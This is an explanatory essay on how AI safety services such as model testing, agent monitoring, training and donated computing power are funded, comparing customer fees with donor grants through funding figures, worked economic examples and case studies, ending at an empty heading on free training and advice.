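# Paying for AI safety services: customer fees and donor funding

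## What AI safety services are and who pays for them

An AI safety service is work that a provider does for an identifiable user to make AI systems safer or to help other people do so. Examples include testing a new model before its release, monitoring software for a company's AI agents, a course for people who want to become safety researchers, and computing power for a university laboratory. Some providers charge the user, others take money from donors and give the service away, and many do both. The source of a provider's income affects whom it serves, how closely anyone watches its costs, whether outsiders can trust what it reports about an AI company, and how fast it can grow.

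This definition excludes much of what people call AI safety work. Publishing research on deception in language models and campaigning for stricter laws, for example, don't serve a particular user. They matter here because they draw on the same donors as services, and funding totals rarely separate the two.

### The users and their providers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use outside organisations to test their models for dangerous capabilities, attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and audit the companies' safety practices. One of these organisations, the US nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors provide nearly all of METR's income, and it accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Governments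 also do this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Businesses that deploy AI have different needs, since they usually build on a model that someone else trained. An essay published by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, divides this market by customer. Firms that build applications on frontier models can buy content screening and monitoring for misuse. Firms and governments that automate critical work can buy software that records what an AI system does, run-time guardrails that block unwanted actions, and tools that detect invented answers. The essay also proposes model certification and insurance linked to safety. Gray Swan is one provider that has paying customers. *Don't default to nonprofit*, a guide for founders from the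 nonprofit funding platform Manifund, lists it with Apollo Research and Goodfire among organisations that sell interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings), agent monitoring or red-teaming. Their buyers include both frontier developers and businesses that use the models, so the two markets overlap.

Safety researchers and their organisations also need more ordinary things, such as engineers, computing power, training, coaching and office space. BlueDot Impact supplies training, and donors pay for it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. Most courses and fellowships in the field are free for participants. By contrast, Manifund's guide lists the office spaces Constellation, Lighthaven and Mox as examples of shared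 infrastructure that a provider can charge other safety organisations to use.

Donors often give computing power in kind. In October 2026 the chip company NVIDIA committed computing power with a stated value of $250 million, over five years, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Donors can also provide expert labour. Mercor, which runs a platform of experts, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026 that covers researchers' hours, the cost of using AI models, and the time of experts from its own platform. There is also a case for buying engineering by the month, because a research group may need a software engineer for eight weeks but not permanently. A provider with many such clients can keep its engineers busy all year, because fluctuations in each client's demand even out across all of them.

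### Ways of paying

The arrangements differ in how much of the cost users pay and who pays the rest. Lightcone Commons, listed in the table, launched in 2026 and runs grant rounds in which evaluators advise donors on AI safety projects. It charges the donors for this.

| Payment model | What the user pays | Who covers the remainder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fee | A price that covers the cost | Nobody | A business buys red-teaming from a commercial provider at a price that covers the work |
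| Discounted fee | Less than the standard price | The provider, from other customers' fees or its own reserves | Lightcone Commons adds 5% to grants, but lowers the fee for donors who move large sums |
| Part subsidy | Part of the cost | A donor or government | An office charges safety organisations half its running costs and raises the other half in grants (an invented case) |
| Free and donor-funded | Nothing | Donors | METR assesses a developer's models without taking the developer's money |
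| Government contract | An agreed price, from public funds | Nobody | METR gives the European AI Office technical assistance |

Providers do not always fit one row. A young company may charge less than its costs for years, with its customers subsidized by investors who expect to get their money back later. A discounted price may still cover costs, because a large customer may cost less to serve per dollar of revenue. Under a government contract, unlike a grant, the government is itself the user and specifies the work it wants.

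### Where the money comes from and what the provider is in law

An organisation's legal form determines whether it can have owners who share in its profits, but not who pays for its work. "Nonprofit" therefore doesn't mean "donor-funded", though people often use it that way.

A nonprofit can charge for its services, but it cannot sell shares to investors. Manifund, for example, is a nonprofit that runs mostly on a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. It could drop the fee and ask donors to support its operations instead, but it prefers the fee because it ties Manifund's income to how useful it is to donors and grantees.

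Companies may also receive grants. BlueDot Impact offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new AI safety and biosecurity projects, and Manifund notes that for-profits can receive them in some cases. Mercor's fund is open to small startups and to public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in the charter. Donors also buy stakes in companies. Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity firms and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. An organisation's mix of funding can also change. Apollo Research started out on grants, and *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that it later raised about $20 million for a public benefit corporation.

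Readers can't learn much about who pays a safety provider from the label "nonprofit" on its website. They have to look at its income.

### Why some services find no buyer

According to Manifund, the commercial model is limited because companies earn money only from excludable goods, sold to users who can pay. A good is excludable if the provider can withhold it from those who do not pay. Three terms from economics help explain where this limit falls in AI safety.

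A *public good* is something that many people can use at once and that its provider cannot keep non-payers from using. The data on AI trends published by Epoch AI, a research organisation, are an example. One person can read them without leaving less for others, and once they are online Epoch AI cannot charge each reader. Every reader therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Donors have funded the work instead. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from the foundation Coefficient Giving, reports a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years. A place on a course or a desk in an office is not a public good, because the provider can turn away anyone who does not pay, so donors would need a different reason to fund these things.

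The same piece of work can be a private service or a public good. When an evaluator tests a model, the developer can buy a confidential report on the results. If the evaluator publishes that report, rival developers, governments and journalists can use it without paying.

An *external benefit* is the part of a service's value that goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose a company is considering monitoring software for its AI agents at a cost of $100,000 a year. The software would save the company $60,000 in expected losses, and would save its customers and other outsiders another $90,000 that they could not recover from the company. (The figures are invented.) The total benefit is $150,000, so the software is worth its cost. The company, looking only at its own accounts, declines. In general, if *b* is the buyer's benefit, *e* the external benefit and *c* the cost, a worthwhile service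 goes unsold at full cost whenever

*b* < *c* < *b* + *e*.

A subsidy of slightly more than *c* − *b*, here $40,000, would change the company's decision. A law that made the company liable for outsiders' losses could do the same without a donor. BlueDot Impact's essay argues for founding companies but accepts that, without regulation, firms cut corners and push risks onto society.

*Willingness to pay* is the most that a user would pay for a service. It depends on the user's budget as well as the service's value. A frontier developer and a doctoral student may both want a month of an engineer's time, priced at $20,000. The developer would readily pay that, while the student, who lives on a stipend, could offer perhaps $1,000. This gap reflects their budgets, so a provider can learn very little from it about whose project would do more for safety.

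### How much money there is

Figures for the field vary widely, mostly because they count different things. None of the totals below covers services alone.

Donors are the most prominent funders in the public record. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million committed in August. It may pay out these commitments over several years. For example, its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two years.

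Manifund lists thirteen funders in its bulletin, which it last updated on 1 November 2026. The seven largest are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Planned allocation to catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; in June the foundation was finalising over $130M in grants |
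| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target from a hiring page since taken down; mostly other donors' money that Longview directs |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Money it planned to mobilise by the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Money from its main grant round only |
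| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first grant round |

With the six smaller funders, the 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. The 2026 total is a rough guide at best because it mixes targets, estimates and upper limits, and counts some dollars twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund does not expect such overlaps to change the overall picture much. It is clearer that the funding is concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half the total, and Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of its money, is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

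Even estimates for past years differ. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put all AI safety grants in 2024 at about $111 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now puts its own 2024 commitments at $168 million. Different definitions of "AI safety" or grants that were not yet public could explain the gap. Comparing the 2026 total with the older estimate would therefore overstate the growth, though Coefficient Giving's own consistent series still shows about a sixfold increase in two years.

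*Announcing Trace* introduced a database in August 2026 that covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders since 2003. The database includes rough estimates for funders that do not report their giving, and Manifund (2026), which maintains it, warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from much larger estimates of future funding, with $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets and $37–100 billion a year in potential spending. This money might go to many causes, and he built his model to estimate how little of it could reach AI safety.

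Investors' money is harder to measure. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts about $369 million in 20 funding rounds in 2024 and $626 million in 25 rounds in 2025. It puts the average round in the first months of 2026 at about $49 million. These figures are less reliable than the donors' own, because New Market Pitch sells market reports and the totals depend heavily on which companies are classed as "AI safety" companies. They also measure investment, which a company can raise in large amounts before it has many customers. The BlueDot Impact essay shows how far investment exceeds philanthropy by citing about $190 billion in venture capital for 2025, but that figure covers all kinds of AI. By New Market Pitch's count, safety companies received about a third of one per cent of that amount.

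The UK government spends heavily on its own AI Security Institute. The 2025 Spending Review, which sets budgets for several years, gave it £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 for testing and research, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum. Some public money reaches outside researchers through pooled funds. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the institute's Alignment Project as a consortium distributing up to £27 million for research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and several foundations.

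The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even before the UK's October increase, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies somewhat under $60 million a year. A bill before Congress in July 2026 would give CAISI $20 million annually, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

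## How charging a price decides who is served

When a provider charges a price, the service goes to users who can afford it and think it is worth at least that much. The provider doesn't have to judge anyone's project. How well this works depends on how closely users' willingness to pay matches the good the service would do, and in AI safety the two can differ widely.

Much of this debate comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their time and money. Its donors have paid for a large part of AI safety work. Coaches, software developers and other specialists in the movement sometimes work for its projects free or at a discount. Critics of this practice think many of them should charge.

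### The case for charging

Suppose a software engineer who can earn $100 an hour from ordinary clients gives free hours to safety organisations instead. An organisation will accept an hour if it is worth anything to them. One that would have paid only $10 will ask for help as readily as one that would have paid $300, and if the engineer helps the first, she gives up $100 to do work worth $10 to them. If she charges $100, that organisation drops out and she can spend the hour on someone else.

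Little of that $100 may be profit. A freelancer's fee has to cover the time she spends on contracts and taxes, and the weeks when she has no client. In an invented example, a comparable employee costs $50 an hour, administration adds 20%, and the freelancer finds paid work for 60% of her time. She then needs to charge $50 × 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = $100 an hour to do as well as the employee. People who give their time away easily overlook these demands on it. One researcher in the movement, who gets many requests for advice, reckons that an hour's meeting at a fixed time is two or three times as burdensome as an hour's task that can wait for a convenient moment. The researcher often can't tell which of these meetings do any good.

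Charging a price can show a provider how much people value a service. Critics of free services illustrate this with a baker who usually makes $300 profit on an order but gives his cakes away to people running effective altruism events. The organisers are grateful and keep ordering, although none of them gets anything like $300 of value from a cake. Nobody tells him that some of his vegan cakes are much better than others. If he knew how little his gift was worth, he would gladly sell his cakes and donate the money, or work for a company that grows meat from cells, but his happy customers give him no reason to suspect it. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* makes the same complaint about nonprofits in general, that few people object to bad service when it is free. If the baker had charged his usual price, the orders would have dried up, and he would have learned that the organisers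 didn't value the cakes that highly.

Free cakes also affect other bakers. In the same story, a woman planning an event for potential donors orders the free cakes without comparing suppliers. They turn out badly, but she sends a thank-you note and tells nobody about the problems. She decides that cakes aren't worth having at such events, so a better baker who might have changed her mind never gets the chance.

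To win a customer from a free competitor, a paid service must be worth more to that customer by more than its entire price. Suppose two engineering teams each cost $100 an hour to run. An hour from the better team is worth $150 to a laboratory, and an hour from the weaker team is worth $80. If the better team charges its cost and the weaker team is free, the laboratory gains $50 an hour from the better team and $80 from the weaker one, so it chooses the weaker team. If both charge $100, it hires the better team, and the weaker one has to improve or close.

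All of this assumes a price near the cost of the work. Bertini, Izaret and Hutchinson (2024), in *Should Your Nonprofit Charge Its Beneficiaries?*, recommend a nominal fee for things that a nonprofit would otherwise give away. They argue that people who pay a little feel more ownership of what they get and engage with it more, and that the income lets the nonprofit expand. One of their examples is a network of solar-powered water kiosks in Ghana. Field trials could test whether small fees have these effects. However, small fees can't do much to ration an expensive service. A $5 charge for a $100 service turns away only people who value it at less than $5, and the provider learns only that the others value it at $5 or more.

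### Selling the hour and donating the money

Instead of working for free, a specialist who wants to help can sell her time on the ordinary market and donate the proceeds to a grantmaker, who passes them to a project to spend on whatever it needs most. Critics of free services have estimated that this does about twice as much good. They call the estimate rough, but it is simple enough that readers can redo it by hand and see where the factor of two comes from.

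The estimate has five inputs:

- The specialist normally charges *p* = $100 an hour.
- Tax and other overhead take a share *t* of that, between 15% and 45%.
- Handling the donation takes a further share *g*, between 1% and 10%, mostly in grantmakers' time.
- The recipient of a free hour would have paid *b* for it, between $30 and $100.
- The specialist chooses recipients less well than a professional grantmaker does, by a factor *k* between 1 (equally well) and 5 (five times worse).

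The donation is then worth *p*(1 − *t*)(1 − *g*), and the free hour is worth *b*/*k*. With the middle of each range for tax and grantmaking costs, the donation delivers

100 × 0.70 × 0.945 ≈ $66.

The middle of the range for the recipient's value is $65, so the two options are practically equal before we consider who is better at choosing recipients. The table shows the results for other values.

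| What the recipient would pay | Free hour, if the specialist chooses as well as a grantmaker | Free hour, if she chooses half as well | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $15 | $66 |
| $65 | $65 | $32.50 | $66 |
| $100 | $100 | $50 | $66 |

In the middle row, donating does twice as much good only because the grantmaker is assumed to choose about twice as well. Defenders of this assumption argue that choosing projects is a grantmaker's job and only a sideline for an engineer or a coach, but they offer no measurements. One grant evaluator who otherwise agrees with them says that evaluators often work at a distance from the projects, handle many applications in little time, and probably get most of their information from the applicant. A specialist who has worked with an organisation for a month may well know more about it than an evaluator does.

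The last row shows the case most favourable to free services, in which recipients would pay the full $100. A free hour then does more good than the donation as long as the grantmaker is less than about 1.5 times as good at choosing. Depending on tax and handling costs, this threshold lies between 1.2 and 2.0 (1.2 to 1.9 in the original estimate). According to the original analysis, most free providers probably don't meet the condition, but travel support for conferences might, since the organisers have already vetted the attendees.

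The 30% tax figure may be too high for a specialist who can deduct her donations. At 10%, the donation is worth $85, which strengthens the case for charging. But the comparison holds only if she would donate the money. If she would keep it, there is no donation to weigh the free hour against, and the hour is worth giving whenever it is worth more to the recipient than her time is to her.

A provider can also ask recipients directly whether they would prefer an hour of her time or a cheque for the amount she could donate instead. By this test, she should sell the hour if the recipient would rather have $66. Like *b* in the estimate, the answer reflects only what the hour is worth to the recipient, so it includes benefits to other people only if the recipient takes them into account.

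### When one price picks the right users

Two rules describe the problem, with *b*, *e* and *c* again standing for the user's own benefit, the external benefit and the cost:

- At a price *p*, a user buys if *b* ≥ *p*.
- The service is worth providing to that user if *b* + *e* ≥ *c*.

If serving a user benefits no one else, a price equal to the cost of service, *c*, means that the users who buy are exactly those worth serving. If serving each user also gives outsiders the same benefit, *e*, a price of *c* − *e* has the same effect. In AI safety, the benefit to outsiders usually varies from one user to the next, which makes it harder for a price to select the right users.

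In this invented example, a software company, a university laboratory and a student each want a service that costs $100 per user to provide. The service is worth $150 to the company, $60 to the laboratory and $40 to the student. In Case 1, the laboratory publishes tools that many others can use, so most of the external benefit comes from serving the laboratory. In Case 2, most of it comes from serving the student.

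| User | Own benefit | External benefit, Case 1 | Net gain, Case 1 | External benefit, Case 2 | Net gain, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $150 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Laboratory | $60 | $80 | $40 | $10 | −$30 |
| Student | $40 | $10 | −$50 | $80 | $20 |

The net gain is the total benefit minus the $100 cost, regardless of who pays that cost. The totals below cover the users who would buy at each price.

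| Price | Who buys | Total net gain, Case 1 | Total net gain, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Company | $50 | $50 |
| $50 | Company and laboratory | $90 | $20 |
| Free | All three | $40 | $40 |
| Best possible choice of users | Company with laboratory (Case 1) or with student (Case 2) | $90 | $70 |

In Case 1, a half-price service is as good as any arrangement. Charging the full cost excludes the laboratory, whose work would be worth the expense, and giving the service away brings in the student, whose work would not. In Case 2, half price is the worst of the three options because it admits the laboratory and still excludes the student. No other single price yields $70 either, because the student will pay at most $40 and the laboratory would also buy at any price that low. To serve only the student, the provider has to treat the two differently, for instance by selecting among applications,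 which requires knowing whose work benefits other people.

The totals also don't show who bears the cost. At the half price, donors contribute $50 for each of two users. From the donors' point of view, the $50 for the company is wasted, since the company would have paid the full price. A discount for the laboratory alone could achieve the same result for $40. Free provision would cost donors $300.

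In the second rule, *c* is the cost of serving one more user. That cost is substantial when each user needs an engineer's time, but it is almost nothing for a recorded course or a piece of software, where any price turns away people worth serving. If a subscription costs $10 a month, someone who values it at $8 won't subscribe, although giving them access would harm nobody. The provider still has to recover the cost of making the product, which gives donors a reason to pay that cost once and make the product free to everyone. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, says that some donors can sensibly pay for charity research that others use for free, because it improves where the others' money goes.

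### Where willingness to pay is a poor guide

#### Benefits to other people

Career advice can benefit other people much more than the person who receives it. The charity 80,000 Hours gives free advice to people who might work on pressing problems, such as AI safety. One of its staff, writing in a personal capacity, explains that the charity wants to reach skilled people who know little about effective altruism, and that a fee would discourage those people in particular. Such a person might be willing to pay very little for a conversation that leads to ten years of useful research, because most of the value goes to others and the person can't yet know that it exists.

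The grant evaluator quoted earlier is unpersuaded by most arguments for free services, and often concludes that a service seeking a grant should be a for-profit company. In the evaluator's view, either the applicants haven't thought of charging, or nobody would pay and they should close down. But closing is the right choice only if the service does little for people other than its customers. If it benefits others enough, it may deserve a subsidy even though nobody would pay for it.

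Still, external benefits are a weaker reason to subsidise some users than others. An organisation that exists to reduce the risks from AI already spends its budget on other people's behalf. When it decides whether a month of engineering is worth $20,000, it considers how much safer the work would make the world, so *b* already includes much of *e*. Its refusal to pay is therefore evidence against the service. When a business buys monitoring software to protect itself, its decision doesn't show how much the software protects outsiders. Even a large external benefit usually justifies a lower price, not a free service, as Case 1 shows.

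#### Users who are short of money

A student may decline a service because they lack the cash. A class in salary negotiation that raised lifetime earnings by 10% for half the people who took it would be worth $100,000 on average to someone who would otherwise earn $2 million. Yet a student might be unable to pay even $1,000, and would have no way to check beforehand whether the class raises earnings that much.

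Economists usually recommend giving poor users money and leaving the price alone. A student with a grant can choose between the class, a different class and a new computer, so the provider still has to offer something worth paying for. Loans or agreements to pay a share of future earnings could also help students pay, without a donor. But all of these take money and effort to arrange, and for small purchases those costs outweigh the benefits. One consultant in effective altruism estimates the likely results of different career choices, which takes $50 to $200 worth of time per client. Students can't afford that, and it would be absurd to ask a grantmaker to assess each of them for a $100 grant. Even inside established organisations, getting permission for a $100 expense can take $400 worth of effort. The argument for giving cash instead of free services is therefore much stronger for a three-month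 engineering project than for an hour of advice.

#### Buyers with uneven grants

Most safety organisations buy services with donors' money, which is unevenly distributed. Suppose that two laboratories would make equally good use of a month of engineering priced at $20,000, but one has an annual budget of $5 million and the other has $150,000. The fee is 0.4% of the first budget and 13% of the second, so only the first laboratory buys the service. In this case, who gets served depends on grantmakers' earlier decisions, including their mistakes.

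Defenders of charging can reply that the richer laboratory may be richer because grantmakers judged its work better. If the grantmakers were wrong, the remedy is a larger grant for the poorer laboratory, which it could spend on engineering or on something it needs more. They can also argue that free services make such mistakes harder to find. If a project receives a $200,000 grant and $100,000 worth of free engineering, it reports costs of only $200,000 and appears to achieve 50% more per dollar than it really does.

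This is a good argument for putting services into grant budgets, but the timing is difficult for grantmakers. An organisation often has to apply months before it knows what help it will need, and a project may turn out harder than expected. Donor-funded engineers can move to another project when that happens. Free help also makes small organisations a little less dependent on their funders. Critics would prefer them to find more funders, but that is hard in a field with one dominant donor.

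Some useful work has no buyer, however well donors distribute their grants. Ten organisations might each gain $15,000 from a shared tool that costs $100,000 to build, but each would rather let the others pay. Volunteer projects may have no manager to apply for a grant and sign a contract. A provider that depends on fees tends to pass over such work because it has nobody to charge.

#### Very few buyers

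The argument that prices carry information depends on having many customers. When thousands of people each decide whether to buy a service, using what they know, their choices are good evidence of what it is worth. But there are only a handful of frontier developers. If one of them cancels a contract for outside testing, the cause may be a reorganised budget rather than the value of the testing, and the provider may have lost a quarter of its market.

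The price also becomes less informative. If a test costs $100,000 to run and is worth $500,000 to the developer, the two sides can settle on any price between those amounts, depending on how badly each needs the deal. A buyer with no serious competitors can keep the price close to cost, so an outsider who saw the contract would learn little about the test's value.

Providers can avoid part of this problem by selling the same skill outside AI safety. Accounting, video editing and ordinary web development have large markets there, so a provider can learn what its work is worth, and a safety organisation has no special reason to buy from a specialist in its own field. This doesn't work for services that require deep knowledge of AI safety, such as judging whether a model's behaviour in a test is evidence of deception.

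There is encouraging but limited evidence that clients will pay for specialised work. A staff member of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) polled colleagues and concluded that the foundation alone had substantial demand for commissioned analysis, one-off projects, ongoing services and temporary staff. The foundation could use a strong analyst for two months, but it made no sense to vet hundreds of applicants and interview ten for so short a job. A consultancy would already have done most of the vetting. The staff member guessed that they would personally need a temporary analyst twice a year, for two to four months each time. At four to eight months of work a year per client, two or three similar clients could keep one analyst fully employed.

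These were only statements of interest, which did not commit anyone to paying. The staff member knew much less about demand from other organisations, and warned that some might have no budget for consultants. Consultancies might also charge a lot for generic advice and polished slides, though clients could then stop hiring them.

In *Hire the CEA Online team for software development & consulting*, Howard and Addison (2024) offered their team's paid software services to projects with a large potential for impact. The team, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, develops the effective altruism movement's main online forum. It had already completed three projects for outside organisations and thought they had gone well. Three projects are too few to show that a market exists, and the offer shows only that the team expected to find customers.

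Even strong demand from Open Philanthropy would have left a consultancy at risk. A provider that sells nearly all its work to one foundation depends on that foundation's decisions to survive, much as a grantee does, even though it charges fees.

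## How donor-funded providers decide who is served

When a service is free, everyone who would benefit from it at all has a reason to request it, so a good provider soon has more requests than it can handle. It then has to decide whom to serve without knowing what anyone would pay. Most donor-funded providers use some mix of eligibility rules, written applications and staff judgement. These methods let them choose users whose work mainly benefits other people, like the student in the earlier three-user example, if they can identify those users.

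### The case for a free shared agency

A software developer made the fullest case for free provision in four posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2021. The developer had spent about three years at an effective altruism organisation, mostly as its only active developer, and proposed that donors fund a shared team of developers to work for the movement's nonprofits at no charge. The series concerns charities in general, mainly their websites. Its first post, *EA tech work is inefficiently allocated & bad for technical career capital* (2021), treats specialised AI work as a separate problem and calls the whole proposal "empirically untested".

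Roughly 90% of the organisations the author counted had no developer, and most of the others had one or two. An organisation with a few weeks of technical work a year could pay a commercial agency perhaps three times what an employee's time would cost, wait for a volunteer, or go without. A shared agency could serve such organisations by selling its time at a discount or giving it away. *Comparing agency organisational models* (2021), the third post, argues for giving it away.

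The author's main reason for a free agency is that some useful projects are too small for anyone to apply for funding. If somebody suggests a tool that many people could use but takes no further part in it, nobody is left to write a grant application or manage a developer, and there may be no legal entity that could receive a grant. A free agency can still build the tool.

Small organisations have a milder version of this problem. A member of one volunteer research group, replying to the series, said the group met for an hour a week and had only a few more hours for everything else, including its research. The group might have paid A$1,000 towards a website worth A$10,000, so a discount of a half or two-thirds would not have been enough. It never applied for a grant, because its members had not heard of anyone getting one for a website and would have needed a quote from an agency first. They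 looked after the website themselves, which took 50 to 100 hours.

Free provision also suits work that would help several organisations but that none of them would buy alone. Examples include the shared tool described in the previous section and shared access to data and software services, which can cost thousands of dollars a month. A developer who works for many clients is well placed to notice when they are all building much the same thing.

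The author also expects a free agency to put its staff to better use as circumstances change. Clients that pay with grant money have to apply for it months ahead. In 2021 one of the movement's main funders took applications three times a year and another took them twice. By the time the money arrives, the project may look less valuable, or a better one may have just missed the deadline. Donors who fund an agency commit to software development in general, and the agency can choose the projects later.

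Finally, the agency would save grantmakers some work. Before paying for a $20,000 database, a grantmaker has to ask whether the database is worth having and whether $20,000 is a sensible price. Developers can answer the second question faster and better. Grantmakers' time has since become scarcer relative to the money available. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, much of the new funding in the field could take years to spend because so few people are available to assess projects. (80,000 Hours, the career advice charity, discloses that the field's largest donor is also its own main funder.)

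The author noted that anyone could have started a discounted agency by offering to work for less, yet by 2021 nobody had done so specifically for the movement. The author took this as a sign that discounts leave some need unmet, or that developers don't find such an agency attractive. It could also mean there was less demand than the series assumes.

### Applications, queues and changes of plan

To pay an agency with grant money, the volunteer group would have had to take at least five steps: explain the problem to the agency, get a price, apply to a funder, return to the agency if the grant came through, and report to the funder afterwards. With a free agency, the group would describe its problem once. The agency would compare the request with others and either refuse it or give a date.

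The series does not settle who should compare projects. Donors would probably want a say in the priorities. Developers know which jobs they can do quickly, which affects the real cost of each project, but they may favour technically interesting work. Donors could insist that the agency divide its time between causes in fixed proportions. Otherwise, a team that cares mostly about AI might keep its cheap hours for AI organisations.

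Suppose an agency has one engineer available for 12 weeks and three requests (the figures are invented). Project A should take 4 weeks and be worth $60,000, B should take 8 weeks and be worth $80,000, and C should take 2 weeks and be worth $18,000. The best plan is A followed by B, worth $140,000. Two weeks into A, the engineer finds that A needs another 8 weeks instead of 2. With 10 weeks left, she can finish A and then do C, worth $78,000 together, or drop A and do B and C, worth $98,000. An agency that doesn't charge for its services can switch at once, but if A's owner had paid for the engineer with a grant, the money would be tied to A.

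But the owner of project A now has a half-finished tool and has lost two weeks. If an agency often switched projects midway, nobody could plan around its help. The author suggests that the agency promise to reach an agreed milestone before switching, consider a project's need for maintenance when ranking it, and perhaps sign a token $1 contract as a public statement of its intentions.

The series also estimates how much a shared team would save, using a simple model of uneven workloads. An organisation's technical work varies between nothing and enough for *K* developers, with every level equally likely. A developer's work is worth *a* times the salary when there is enough of it to do. Even if the organisation hires the best number of developers, it sometimes has too many and sometimes too few. Measured in salaries, the average loss compared with perfect staffing is

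*L* = *K*(*a* − 1) / 2*a*.

With *K* = 2 and *a* = 3, this comes to 0.67 of a salary for each organisation, or 5.3 salaries for eight of them. If their workloads vary independently, the peaks and troughs partly cancel out, so a shared team's loss grows with the square root of the number of organisations. Sharing a team would then reduce the eight organisations' total loss to 5.3 ÷ √8 ≈ 1.9 salaries, saving each about 43% of a salary. With *a* = 1.2, each would save only 11% of a salary.

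Safety researchers' workloads may not be independent, because many researchers work towards the same conference deadlines. If the correlation between any two clients' workloads were 0.5, sharing a team of this size would remove only a quarter of the loss, instead of the nearly two-thirds it would remove if workloads were independent. A fee-charging agency with the same clients would reduce the loss just as much as a free service, though it might have to renegotiate contracts to move staff between clients.

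The Altruistic Agency, essentially one experienced developer with a grant, tried the idea within a year, offering free technical help to effective altruism organisations from January to June 2022. The agency describes its typical clients as having no permanent technical staff and a list of undone jobs that had been growing for months or longer. The founder reported the results in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* (2022), written after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had been about to pay for the agency's expansion.

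He worked with about 45 organisations and individuals, on jobs that ranged from fixing website bugs to security audits. In the median case, he solved a problem in a fifth of the time the client would have needed, and he estimated that he saved clients at least 900 hours. The grant paid for six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours, so if his estimate is right, clients saved slightly less time than the grant paid for. The pilot was still a good use of money if an hour of a client's time was worth more than an hour of his, or if some of the jobs would otherwise never have been done. Several clients praised the work publicly, but people rarely criticise help they get for free. Open Philanthropy also gave the agency $30,000.

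The pilot shows why the model appeals to grantmakers, since a single grant decision led to help for 45 clients. But the agency was over capacity almost from the start, and client work was delayed because its founder also had to run the organisation. Because the service was free, high demand doesn't show how many of those clients badly needed his help.

### Free computing power

Computing power is expensive enough that free providers have to be selective. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a *Compute Cluster* programme that gives safety researchers technical support and free use of 256 A100 GPUs, chips widely used to train and run AI models. Running continuously, these chips provide about 2.2 million chip-hours a year, which would be worth about $3.4 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour.

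Researchers qualify based on the subject of their work. The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as its accuracy on typical tasks or its reasoning on typical problems. It also excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. The Center's staff must approve each new project, even for researchers who already have access.

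The Center could not enforce this rule through pricing. The same chips can train a more capable model or test a safety method, and the team that expects to earn money from the more capable model can usually bid more. If the Center auctioned its chip-hours, it might well end up serving the work it set out to exclude.

The rule requires judgement, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful. Other funders have different rules. SDSC (2024), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, describes a US government call for proposals to use advanced computers for AI research. The call's goals included testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. They also included improving the accuracy of models, which the Center for AI Safety might count as general capabilities. A researcher with a project on accuracy could therefore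 be eligible for the government scheme but not the Center's.

The Center for AI Safety also filtered applicants more crudely, by job title. Its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* page said that applications were closed for the time being and that, because capacity was limited, the cluster was mainly for professors. Checking whether an applicant is a professor takes seconds, and professors have students who can use the chips. But this filter works against independent researchers, who are also less likely to have access to a university's computers.

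A provider should be more selective when its machines are busy. If chips would otherwise sit idle, another project costs little more than electricity and some support, so turning it away is wasteful, but when the cluster is full, every new job delays someone else's. A provider could accept almost any safety project at quiet times and choose more carefully when demand is high, such as in the weeks before a conference deadline.

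### Free training and advice

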